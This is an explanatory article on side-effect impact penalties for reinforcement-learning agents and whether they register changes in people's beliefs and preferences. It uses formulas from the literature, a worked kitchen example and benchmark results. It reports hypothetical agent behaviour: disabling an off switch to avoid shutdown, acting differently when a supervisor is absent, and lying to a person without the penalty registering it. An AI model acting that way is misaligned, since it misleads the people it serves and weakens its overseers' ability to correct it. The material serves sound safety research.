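# Extending impact penalties to changes in human beliefs and preferences

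## What an impact penalty is and how it is computed

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward to describe a task, but the description nearly always leaves something out. They can penalize change in general instead of listing every kind of damage. The best-known penalties date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers tested them on physical things such as vases, boxes and conveyor belts. An assistant that deals with people can also change their beliefs and preferences. Whether the same formulas can cover those changes is far less settled, and depends on exactly what the formulas compute.

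### Side effects

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or scratch the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

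A side effect, in this sense, is a change that the agent causes and that its stated objective neither asks for nor forbids. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect human preferences and a disturbance tends to move the world away from that state. There is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is to penalise "change to the environment", though the paper notes that someone has to define what counts as change. A spinning fan is either a constant feature of a room or an endless series of changes, depending on how the designer describes the room's state. Whether a person in the room changing her mind counts as a change also depends on that description.

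### States, actions and values

The penalties rely on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, as the agent's model defines it. For the robot, the state might be its own position, the position of the box and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state leads to only one possible next state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Work on side effects usually adds a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

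Rewards that arrive later count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step away, 0.81 at two steps and about 0.35 at ten. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives 1/(1−γ) as a rough horizon. By that many steps, a reward's weight has fallen to a little over a third, and it keeps falling exponentially.

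The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends on the policy, and the penalties below use the value under the best available policy. A Q-value is the same quantity for a state and a particular first action. Value indicates how good the agent's position is for a given purpose, and all three measures below compare positions.

So far the agent sees the whole state. Under partial observability, its observations reveal only part of the state, and it has to act on the history of what it has observed. People are nearly always in this situation. For example, two people in front of the same closed cupboard may act differently because one of them saw somebody empty it an hour ago.

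### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, separated the penalty into parts that a designer can choose independently. At every step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state and *s′* is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure *d* expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The scaling parameter β sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the side-effects literature as a baseline plus a penalty for departing from it.

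Two examples show the effect of β. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large reward for the omelette, so the agent goes round the vase and breaks the eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however much the designer wanted one. But because β is a single number, it does not distinguish eggs from vases. The agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for the omelette is larger, and a large enough reward for any task would also outweigh the penalty for a lot of damage.

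The choice of β therefore matters. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which outcome is safe, but a designer who could specify the safe outcome would hardly need the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that requires less knowledge, choosing the highest β that still lets the agent complete its current task.

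Three baselines recur in this literature. The starting state baseline is the state when the agent started work. The inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action. An unsuitable baseline can give the agent a reason to stop events that would have happened anyway (interference) or to undo the wanted result of its own task (offsetting).

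### Three measures of deviation

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It needs a notion of reachability, which for a target state *y* and a present state *x* is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from *x* to *y*. A state that the agent already occupies has reachability 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three certain steps away has reachability 0.9³, or 0.729, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. If the designer sets γ to 1, distance stops mattering and reachability becomes the best chance of ever getting there.

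A penalty of one minus the reachability of the baseline has an obvious defect. Once the agent has broken a single vase, the baseline is out of reach and the penalty stands at its maximum, so that breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. **Relative reachability**, the remedy that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at all states and not only at the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

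For every state *x* in the environment, the penalty takes how easily the agent could have reached *x* from the baseline and subtracts how easily it can reach *x* now. The `max` in the formula sets any gain to zero, which makes this a truncated difference, and the penalty is the average over all states. The agent is now penalized for breaking a second vase, because it can no longer reach the states in which that vase was whole. The penalty also distinguishes between ways of moving a box that is in the agent's way. The agent cannot restore the exact starting state whether it pushes the box aside or into a corner, but the corner rules out many more arrangements of the room, so the penalty is larger.

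Reachability gives every state the same importance. **Attainable utility** replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the thought that designers make mistakes in reward functions and then correct them. A correction is useful only if the agent can still do what the corrected reward describes. Nobody knows in advance what that will be, so the agent should keep its ability to pursue a whole set of other reward functions. In the averaged form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

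$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

where *V_r* is the best value the agent could obtain if *r* were its reward function. The measure is thus the average amount by which the agent's prospects, over a set of alternative goals, differ from what they would have been at the baseline.

The original formula, from Turner and colleagues, is slightly different. It adds up the absolute differences between the Q-value of the chosen action and the Q-value of doing nothing, divides by the total Q-value of doing nothing, and multiplies by a weight λ that corresponds to β. The division gives λ a natural ceiling of 1 in their test environments. There, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode and prevents it from pursuing the other goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1 before weighting by λ,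 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

The auxiliary reward functions did not have to resemble anything a designer cared about. Turner and colleagues generated thirty at random by default and found that as few as five were enough. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve many others.

The vertical bars in the formula mark an absolute difference, so the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so if the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it, disabling the switch raises its prospects for every goal. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. The drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, is that counting gains can impede desirable changes more than a loss-only penalty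 would. Designers can make this choice separately from the others, for example by combining reachability with absolute differences or attainable utility with truncated ones. Attainable utility becomes reachability if the set contains one reward function per state, each giving 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere, provided that the agent cannot come back to that state later in the episode.

**Future-task reward** turns the penalty into a bonus by giving the agent extra reward for staying able to complete a possible later task. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reason that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same room. If the agent breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Each possible task is to reach one goal state, and the prior over tasks is uniform, so every state of the environment is equally likely to be the goal.

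Left at that, the scheme would pay the agent to preserve options that were going to disappear anyway, for instance by taking food away from a person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference agent. While the real agent works on its task, a baseline policy such as doing nothing runs for the same number of steps in a hypothetical copy of the environment and arrives at the state *s′*. From there a reference agent heads for the goal of the future task, and the real agent heads for it from *s*. The reward comes only when both have arrived. The full expression is

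$$r_{aux}(s, s') = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s, s')$$

with *F(i)* = 1/|S| as the uniform prior and *D* equal to 1 at the end of the current task and to 1 − γ before it. *V_i* is the discounted value of having both agents at goal *i*. The agent earns the most from a future task when it can complete it at least as quickly as the reference agent, and being quicker earns nothing more.

In a deterministic environment, the future-task bonus is equivalent to relative reachability. If the real agent needs *n* steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs *n′*, the reward comes only when the slower agent arrives, so *V_i* is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reference agent is one step from the goal and the real agent is three steps away. The future-task value is then 0.9^3 = 0.729, and relative reachability gives a loss of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. The two always add up to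 the reference agent's own value, γ^n′ (here 0.9). With an inaction baseline, the real agent cannot change that value, so maximising the bonus is the same problem as minimising the loss. The equivalence does not hold in general in stochastic environments, where *V_i* is an average over many possible pairs of travel times.

Computing these penalties exactly takes a lot of computation. The 2018 experiments stored reachability for all pairs of states, updated the store after each move the agent made, and used a perfect model of the environment to work out what inaction would have led to. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is not tractable beyond small grid worlds, which are board-like environments where an agent moves from square to square. For the future tasks method, they sampled ten possible goals at a time and also trained a neural network to estimate the values. The network avoided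 side effects less reliably than the exact computation, but the exact computation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. Attainable utility has been applied at the largest scale. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied it to large, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward function was enough to avoid many side effects.

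### Beliefs and preferences

These formulas are defined over states and do not refer to people. The designer chooses what a state contains and can include a mental variable, which records what a person believes or prefers. Beliefs and preferences behave differently once they are part of the state.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) is about side effects on someone's knowledge or beliefs, which it calls epistemic side effects. Klassen et al. note that commonly used reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on beliefs. They distinguish knowledge from belief only by requiring that knowledge be true, so a person can lose knowledge without any change in her mind. For example, if somebody eats the cake in the fridge, the person who meant to have it after dinner still believes it is there, but that belief is now false.

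Unlike a belief, a preference cannot be checked against the facts. Looking in a cupboard can show that the medicine is not on the left, but it cannot show that a person is mistaken in preferring syrup to tablets. Preferences do often rest on beliefs. Someone may want to open the right-hand cupboard because she thinks the medicine is there, and stop wanting to when she learns otherwise, but her error was in the belief. The designer of an impact penalty can compare a belief with both the baseline and the facts, and so can ask whether the agent has left a person mistaken. Preferences cannot be compared with the facts in this way, so a penalty on changing them depends more heavily on the baseline.

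"Belief" can also mean the assistant's own probability distribution over possible states of the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the word this way in its "belief-based" penalty, which extends attainable utility to partial observability. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of a set of auxiliary goals as that distribution shifts. What humans think affects the penalty only if the designer has already made it part of the state.

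### Two cupboards

The following small example is invented, but it uses formulas from the literature to put numbers on these ideas. A kitchen has a left and a right cupboard, one of which contains medicine. A person who will need the medicine cannot see inside the cupboards and believes either that it is on the left or that it is on the right. A robot that can see everything has an errand to run in the same kitchen.

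Each state is a pair giving where the medicine is and where the person thinks it is, so there are four states. The medicine starts in the left cupboard and the person believes it is there, so the first state is (left, left). In one step the robot can move the medicine to the other cupboard, tell the person it is in the left or right cupboard, or do nothing. The person believes whatever the robot says. The errand goes faster if the medicine ends up on the right, and the reward for the errand does not depend on the person.

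If the robot moves the medicine without telling the person, the result is (right, left), and she will open the wrong cupboard. If it leaves the medicine in place but tells her it is in the right-hand cupboard, the result is (left, right), and she is just as mistaken, this time because of what the robot said. In (right, right), the medicine is in a new place and she knows it.

The discount factor is 0.9 and the baseline is inaction. Nothing in this kitchen changes unless the robot acts, so the baseline stays at (left, left) throughout. To get from there to (right, right), the robot has to move the medicine and name the right-hand cupboard, in either order. That takes two steps, and the reachability of (right, right) from the start is

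$$R\big((\text{left, left});\ (\text{right, right})\big) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$$

The 0.81 measures how easily the robot can bring that state about, not how easily the person can find her medicine. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that future-task reward and attainable utility also protect the agent's own options.

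## Checking whether a penalty registers changes in people's minds

The kitchen has four states only because its description includes what the person believes. A designer applying a published penalty to the same kitchen would probably start with two states, one with the medicine on the left and one with it on the right, because researchers have described nearly all their test environments in purely physical terms. Whether the penalty counts a change in the person's mind depends on what the state contains, what the formula adds up and what the agent can undo. A designer can check these three things on paper, in that order, before running anything.

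### Three checks

The state check is whether the state contains a mental variable. If it doesn't, two situations that differ only in what a person believes are the same state, and the penalty for turning one into the other is zero, whatever the designer chooses for γ, β and the baseline. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces side effects to models that cover only some aspects of the environment, and notes that an agent may not observe a side effect at all, depending on its state representation and sensors. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car swerved left and right several times to work out its position in the lane, which could startle the driver or cause panic on hilly roads. If the model records only the car's position and speed, the state is the same whether the driver is calm or frightened.

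The dependence check tests whether any quantity in the formula varies with the mental variable. Relative reachability in its exact form passes automatically because it averages over every state, and a uniform prior over future tasks also passes automatically. The random auxiliary rewards of Turner and colleagues pass too. They gave each state its own random number between 0 and 1, so two states that differ only in a belief will almost certainly have different numbers. Their suggestion for larger environments is more likely to fail. An agent would learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and the Q-functions from those jobs would become the auxiliary set for a more ambitious one. This agent is penalized for anything that affects vases, cleanliness or widgets, but not for misleading a colleague about a delivery date, even if the state records the colleague's belief, unless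 the mistake interferes with one of those jobs.

The reversal check tests whether the agent could restore the earlier state of mind by itself. All three measures depend on what the agent can still bring about, so they assign only a small penalty to a change it can undo. With γ set to 1, relative reachability assigns no penalty to such a change, because it penalizes only irreversible ones. A robot that has lied to someone and could correct the false belief by speaking again therefore receives no penalty, even if it never does.

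Discounting adds a charge for the time a correction would take, but the charge is small. In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues proved a limit for attainable utility. Suppose the agent can certainly get from state *s* to state *s′* in *k₁* steps and back in *k₂*. For any reward function *R* with values between 0 and 1,

$$|V_R(s) - V_R(s')| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the robot can tell a lie in one step and correct it in one step, the lie changes any attainable value by at most 1. The largest value that any state can have is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 33 for γ = 0.97, so the change is at most 10% of the maximum in the first case and 3% in the second.

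Whether one sentence would correct the lie depends on the person. In the kitchen example, she believes whatever the robot says, so a correction always works. Someone who had caught the robot lying might not believe its correction, and a designer who wants the penalty to reflect this has to make the person's trust part of the state. Saisubramanian and colleagues separate side effects that the agent can reverse from those that need outside help, such as marks on a wall that someone else has to repaint. A belief that the agent can no longer correct is like those marks, and the penalty counts it as a loss.

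### The kitchen with cupboards only

With only the medicine's location in the state, the kitchen fails the state check. With γ still at 0.9 and inaction as the baseline, suppose that the robot moves the medicine to the right without a word. From the baseline, the left-hand state had reachability 1 and the right-hand state 0.9. Now the two values have changed places, so relative reachability is

$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(1-0.9,\ 0) + \max(0.9-1,\ 0)\big] = 0.05$$

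before multiplication by β. With γ = 1, both states are fully reachable from either side and the penalty is 0.

The 0.05 penalty reflects only the one step the robot would need to put the medicine back, so it stays the same if the robot tells her about the move. Telling her takes another step, which delays the errand and lowers its discounted reward, so the robot has a slight reason to keep quiet. If the robot leaves the medicine where it is and tells her that it is on the right, the penalty is 0, because the state has not changed.

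Future-task reward gives the same result. If the robot does nothing, its average value over the two possible goals is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. After the move, the average is 0.9, a loss of 0.05. The lie causes no loss. Attainable utility, with one reward per cupboard paid once on arrival, gives a penalty of 0.10 for the move, because it also counts the gain on the right-hand side, and 0 for the lie.

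### When a belief has physical consequences

A false belief can still affect the penalty through what the person does next. Suppose she goes for her medicine at noon, opens the cupboard where she thinks it is, and misses the day's dose if she is wrong. The designer leaves her belief out of the state but includes the dose, so there are again four states: medicine left or right, dose taken or missed. The robot can move the medicine after noon but cannot make up a missed dose.

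If the robot lied to her in the morning, she misses the dose she would have taken had it done nothing. From the baseline, the robot could reach the two states in which she took the dose. Now it can reach neither, so with γ = 1 relative reachability is 2/4, or 0.5. The penalty registers the lie, but several hours late and only because she missed a dose. If she had not needed the medicine that day, the penalty would not have registered the lie at all.

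Even this much relies on a baseline that correctly predicts which cupboard she would have opened. A Markov decision process assumes that the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. Here the medicine is in the left cupboard every morning, but which door she opens depends on what the robot told her. If the robot lies on one morning in four, a model fitted to those days will give her a 25% chance of opening the wrong cupboard on any day, even though anyone who knew her belief could predict her choice perfectly. The designer could make the prediction depend on the whole history, but the process would then no longer be Markovian, and none of the three formulas takes a history as input.

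Errors in the model carry over into the penalty. On a day when the robot lied, the baseline contains a taken dose with probability 0.75, so the average penalty is 0.375. On a day when the robot did nothing, the baseline contains a missed dose with probability 0.25, so the average penalty is 0.125. If the model included her belief, these penalties would be 0.5 and 0.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a false belief that the agent caused earlier becomes part of the baseline, so later steps don't penalize it. In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts. A model of the environment runs forward from both the current state and the baseline state with the agent doing nothing, and the penalty compares the two futures. If the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole, but it breaks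 a few steps later in the rollout from the current state and not in the other. A lie can also have delayed effects, but if the state doesn't include beliefs, the state after the lie is identical to the state after silence. Both rollouts then start from the same state, and the difference between them is zero.

### People in the standard grid worlds

Researchers tested these penalties in environments that include very little about people. Sushi, Vase, Box and Soko-coin appear in the papers by Krakovna and colleagues. Damage, Interference and Correction appear in the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, which also uses Box under the name Options. Box comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small DeepMind environments that illustrate eight safety problems, one of which is side effects. The other rows of the table come from the same set.

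| Environment | What represents a person | What the agent can change about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | A rule that removes the dish at the end of the belt | Whether the dish arrives |
| Vase, Box, Soko-coin | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damage | A figure that paces back and forth | Whether the figure is still there |
| Interference | A figure in the path of a moving pallet | Whether the pallet arrives |
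| Correction | An off switch | Whether the switch works |
| Off-switch | A tile that stops the agent half the time | Whether the tile works |
| Absent supervisor | A random variable, present or absent | Nothing |
| Friend or foe | A program that guesses the agent's next choice | The guess |
| Tomato watering, boat race, whisky and gold, lava world, island navigation | Nothing | Nothing |

Sushi represents its hungry diner only by a rule: the conveyor belt moves one square after every action by the agent, and the dish disappears when it reaches the end. The diner has no expectations, cannot go hungry and cannot order something else. Similarly, the off-switch environment has a story about warehouse workers whom the agent must not run into, but the grid represents them only by the tile that interrupts the agent.

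Damage comes closer, since the human has a position. If the agent bumps into the human, the human vanishes, and every state that contains the human becomes unreachable. Every penalized agent that Turner and colleagues tried avoided the collision, whichever baseline or deviation measure it used, while the agent without a penalty walked into the human. This is good evidence that these formulas can register physical harm to a person, but not that they can register fear, because the simulated human would walk on exactly as before after a narrow escape.

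Friend or foe is the only environment in the table with anything resembling a belief. The agent chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a "friend" has predicted the choice from the agent's past choices and put the reward in the box the agent is more likely to pick. In another, a "foe" has put it in the less likely one. The agent cannot observe the prediction, so the environment is partially observable, as Leike and colleagues note. They did not test an impact penalty there, and it would have been an odd place for one. The best strategy with the friend is to keep picking the same box so that the friend learns to expect it, which makes changing the friend's belief part of the task rather than a side effect.

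In the tomato watering environment, the agent itself has the false observation, because it sees every tomato plant as watered when it has a bucket over its head. In the absent supervisor environment, the agent always knows whether the supervisor is there, and the supervisor never learns what happened during an absence. Leike and colleagues mention a variant in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view. In that variant, a penalty on changes in what people know would have something to measure. They say they left out problems with several agents because these were harder to specify as grid worlds.

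Several things needed to test a penalty on changes of mind are therefore missing. The human figures don't observe anything, so no fact can be hidden from them, and they can't draw a wrong conclusion from seeing or not seeing the agent move an object. The agent can move and sometimes stand still, but it has no action whose only direct effect is to tell somebody something. The human figures also have no goals, and their behavior doesn't depend on what they know. For example, the pacing figure in Damage walks the same line whatever the agent does, until the agent hits it. A perfect score across the whole table would not show that an agent can avoid misleading people.

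### Auxiliary rewards built from game screens

Larger environments do not necessarily represent people in more detail. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a benchmark for side effects, the Game of Life environment in which Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in 2020. The agent earns points by creating or removing patterns of cells, in levels that may also hold walls, trees, crates to push and "spawners" that produce new cells at random. Green patterns earn the agent no points and are often fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley write that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, including for interactions with other agents, and that this is well beyond the scope of their paper.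 The first version has no tasks with several agents, though they designed it so that others could add some.

SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, too many to give each its own random reward, so Turner and colleagues built an auxiliary reward from images of the game. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected images of the screen at reduced resolution. They then trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each image into a single number and roughly rebuild the image from that number. That number was the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, then 3.9 million learning the real task with a penalty for changing the Q-value relative to doing nothing.

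The results varied with the task. In levels with spawners, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward of an otherwise similar agent without the penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. In a simpler version without spawners, side effects fell to about 28%. When the task was to remove red cells, the penalty eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. In levels with more green cells, side effects stood at 63%, and the agent lost some reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that tracking one reward function is enough because destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many reward functions at once, including almost any one that might be chosen.

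That explanation does not apply to beliefs. It requires the damage to affect many goals at once, and a change of mind that alters nothing on the screen affects none of them. A reward computed from a picture is the same for any two situations that look the same. Their Q-values could still differ, because these also depend on later pictures, and a misled person may go on to do something visible. But an agent that learns its Q-function from the pictures can only learn an average over both situations, as the fitted model of the kitchen did. Adding more auxiliary rewards of this kind would not help, because they would all be computed from the same pictures. Turner and colleagues also found that four or eight auxiliary rewards performed worse than one.

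A screen could contain traces of a mental state, such as a facial expression or a typed reply, but reducing the resolution and compressing the image to a single number may remove them. The autoencoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the whole picture, and a small change in somebody's face is a small part of that. The SafeLife experiments could not have tested this. Turner and colleagues write that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent", and that nobody had yet evaluated attainable utility in partially observable environments. Yet their introduction lists the radicalization of users by content recommenders among the side effects they hope to minimize. Radicalization is a change in beliefs and preferences, so a recommender that used their method would need an auxiliary reward that depends on what its users think.

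### Scores from language models

A more recent descendant of attainable utility gets around the screen by having language models read text. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a penalty for agents built on language models in which several "overseers" score each action the agent is considering. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

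where *q_i* is the score from overseer *i* and *a₀* is a cautious baseline action. The formula is the one from 2019 without its scaling, but *q_i* no longer has to be a Q-value. It can be any number that a program attaches to an action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. After every step, λ rises if the action caused a violation and falls if it did not, so that the long-run rate of violations settles at a target that the designer chooses.

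One test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players often gain by behaving badly. The benchmark labels 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception and betrayal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no do-nothing action, so the baseline in every scene was the action with the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the agent's violation rate without oversight was 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward did not fall.

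This penalty passes the dependence check, which the grid-world versions could not, because scores for honesty and trust depend directly on how an action changes someone else's beliefs. Whether it passes the state check is less clear. The state is a passage of story, and it includes a character's beliefs only as far as the text states them or a reader can infer them. If the passage leaves out that the innkeeper saw the theft, no overseer can tell that a denial will fail to convince him.

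The reversal check hardly applies when the penalty is based on overseers' scores, because an overseer scores the action itself, whereas a Q-value estimates what the agent can still achieve. A lie that the agent could take back on its next turn is penalized as heavily as the overseers decide, which is probably an improvement for an honesty penalty. However, the score reflects the attempt to deceive rather than its result, so an obvious lie that nobody believes may be penalized more than a true remark chosen to mislead.

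Taking the absolute difference also penalizes improvements in these scores. If the honesty overseer gives the baseline action 4 out of 10 and another action 9, the more honest action gets a penalty of 5, the same as if honesty had dropped from 9 to 4. Choosing the baseline for its low number of violations makes this less likely, but an action can avoid every listed violation and still be evasive.

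Further calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the benchmark's 13 categories to produce the violation rates, which pool all the categories. An agent could therefore halve its rate by stealing less while deceiving the other characters as often as before. The rates also count only avoidable violations, those beyond the least bad action available, so a scene in which every option involves the same lie adds nothing to the total.

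## Adding beliefs to the state

A designer whose model fails the state check can add a variable for what the person believes. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that models learned from data may have vocabularies large enough to describe side effects the designer did not think of. Beliefs are a hard case because nobody can observe them directly, so the designer will probably have to choose how to represent them. That choice affects the number of states and the kinds of mistake the model can describe.

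### Ways to represent a belief

The simplest way to represent beliefs is one variable per fact with three values: the person believes it, believes the opposite, or is unsure. The kitchen example has used only the first two so far, and adding "unsure" takes it from four states to six. "Unsure" is useful because a robot can leave someone unsure without deceiving her, for instance by moving things around while she can hear it but not see it.

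Each yes/no fact then has two possible truth values and three possible beliefs, so a model with *n* facts has 6^n states instead of 2^n. Ten facts give 60,466,176 states instead of 1,024. A second person with her own beliefs raises the count to 18^n, or about 3.6 trillion for ten facts. Exact relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states. For ten facts, that is about a million numbers without beliefs and about 3.7 quadrillion with one person's beliefs.

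Separate variables also lose the links between facts. Suppose the robot admits that it has moved either her medicine or her glasses but won't say which. The model records that she is now unsure about both, but not that she will know the medicine has moved if she finds her glasses where she left them. To keep such links, the designer can record the whole set of arrangements she considers possible. With two facts there are 15 such sets, against 9 combinations of separate beliefs. With three facts there are 255 sets against 27 combinations, and with ten facts the number of sets has 309 digits.

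A probability distribution also records how confident a person is. Someone who is 60% sure that the medicine is on the left and someone who is 99% sure will both open the left-hand cupboard first, but the less certain one is more likely to check the other cupboard before concluding that she has run out. A full distribution over ten yes/no facts takes 1,023 numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, and the average that relative reachability takes over all states is undefined until the designer rounds the numbers. Even with one probability per fact, rounded to the nearest tenth, ten facts give about 27 trillion states.

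The designer can also store what the person has seen and heard instead of describing her beliefs. In their paper on epistemic side effects, Klassen and colleagues do this with a value function *V(h, s)*, where *h* is the person's history of observations and *s* is the physical state. The history determines what she will do, and the state determines how the environment responds. This was enough for a robot to avoid misleading a person in their kitchen experiments, but they list two drawbacks. Human tasks whose purpose is to find something out are hard to describe, and a false belief cannot be penalized directly, since it counts only if it makes the person worse off.

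Histories are also a poor fit for reachability. If she makes one of four possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps. A history can only get longer, so once the robot has done anything she notices, her history can never match the one she would have had under inaction, and every state that was reachable from the baseline becomes unreachable. The penalty is therefore the same whether she heard a lie, a true statement or a cough. Relative reachability was meant to fix this same defect in the case of the vases.

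### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose a carer watches the robot move the medicine and wrongly assumes that the patient saw it too. She therefore sees no reason to mention it. Everything she believes about the medicine is true, and the harm comes from her mistake about what the patient believes.

Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge and belief, can represent people's beliefs. A model consists of possible worlds and, for each person, links from every world to the worlds she would consider possible there. She believes a statement if it holds in every world her links lead to from the actual one. Those worlds have links too, including other people's, so the model also determines what she thinks others believe.

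With this much detail, it may be impossible to compute what the robot can bring about. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal, given a starting model and a set of available actions. The goal is usually about what people know or believe. In general the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that it remains undecidable with two or more agents even if no action changes anything physical and the conditions for an action never refer to beliefs about beliefs.

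The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be undecidable. Each tile in a set has one string of 0s and 1s along its top and another along its bottom, and the question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same string along both edges. Achilleos designed actions that first add tiles to a chain of possible worlds and then remove matching symbols from its end, so that a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Whether a plan exists is decidable when there is a single agent who knows what it does not know.

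A program would have to solve this problem for every state to compute relative reachability without discounting. With discounting, it can approximate the answer by ignoring distant states. If γ = 0.9, a state 44 or more steps away has a reachability below 0.01, so the program can stop searching at 44 steps, but the number of action sequences still multiplies with each step until then.

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), the problem is decidable if the conditions for actions refer only to physical facts, but the known bound on computing time gains another exponential with each level of nesting in the goal. The complexity is much lower if actions also cannot change the physical world, which rules out a robot that moves medicine. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) restores decidability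 by limiting how far agents can reason about each other's knowledge. Its logic covers only knowledge, which must be true, so it cannot describe a person the robot has deceived.

*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) restricts the beliefs themselves. Each state is a list of simple statements, such as "Ann believes *p*" or "Ann believes that Bob considers *p* possible". The designer limits how deeply beliefs can nest, and no belief may contain an "or", so the medicine-or-glasses case again cannot be represented. With these limits, a program can check a statement against the list in polynomial time, and every statement becomes an ordinary yes/no variable that standard planning software can handle. Leaving out beliefs about one's own beliefs, ten facts and five people give 220 such variables with one level of belief, 1,820 with two and 14,620 with three.

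None of these models captures how disorderly real people's beliefs are. As Klassen and colleagues note, people in classical epistemic logic believe everything that follows from their beliefs, whereas real people miss inferences, contradict themselves and forget. Klassen and colleagues suggest that learned models might eventually replace the hand-made ones, perhaps by using a language model to predict what someone would believe.

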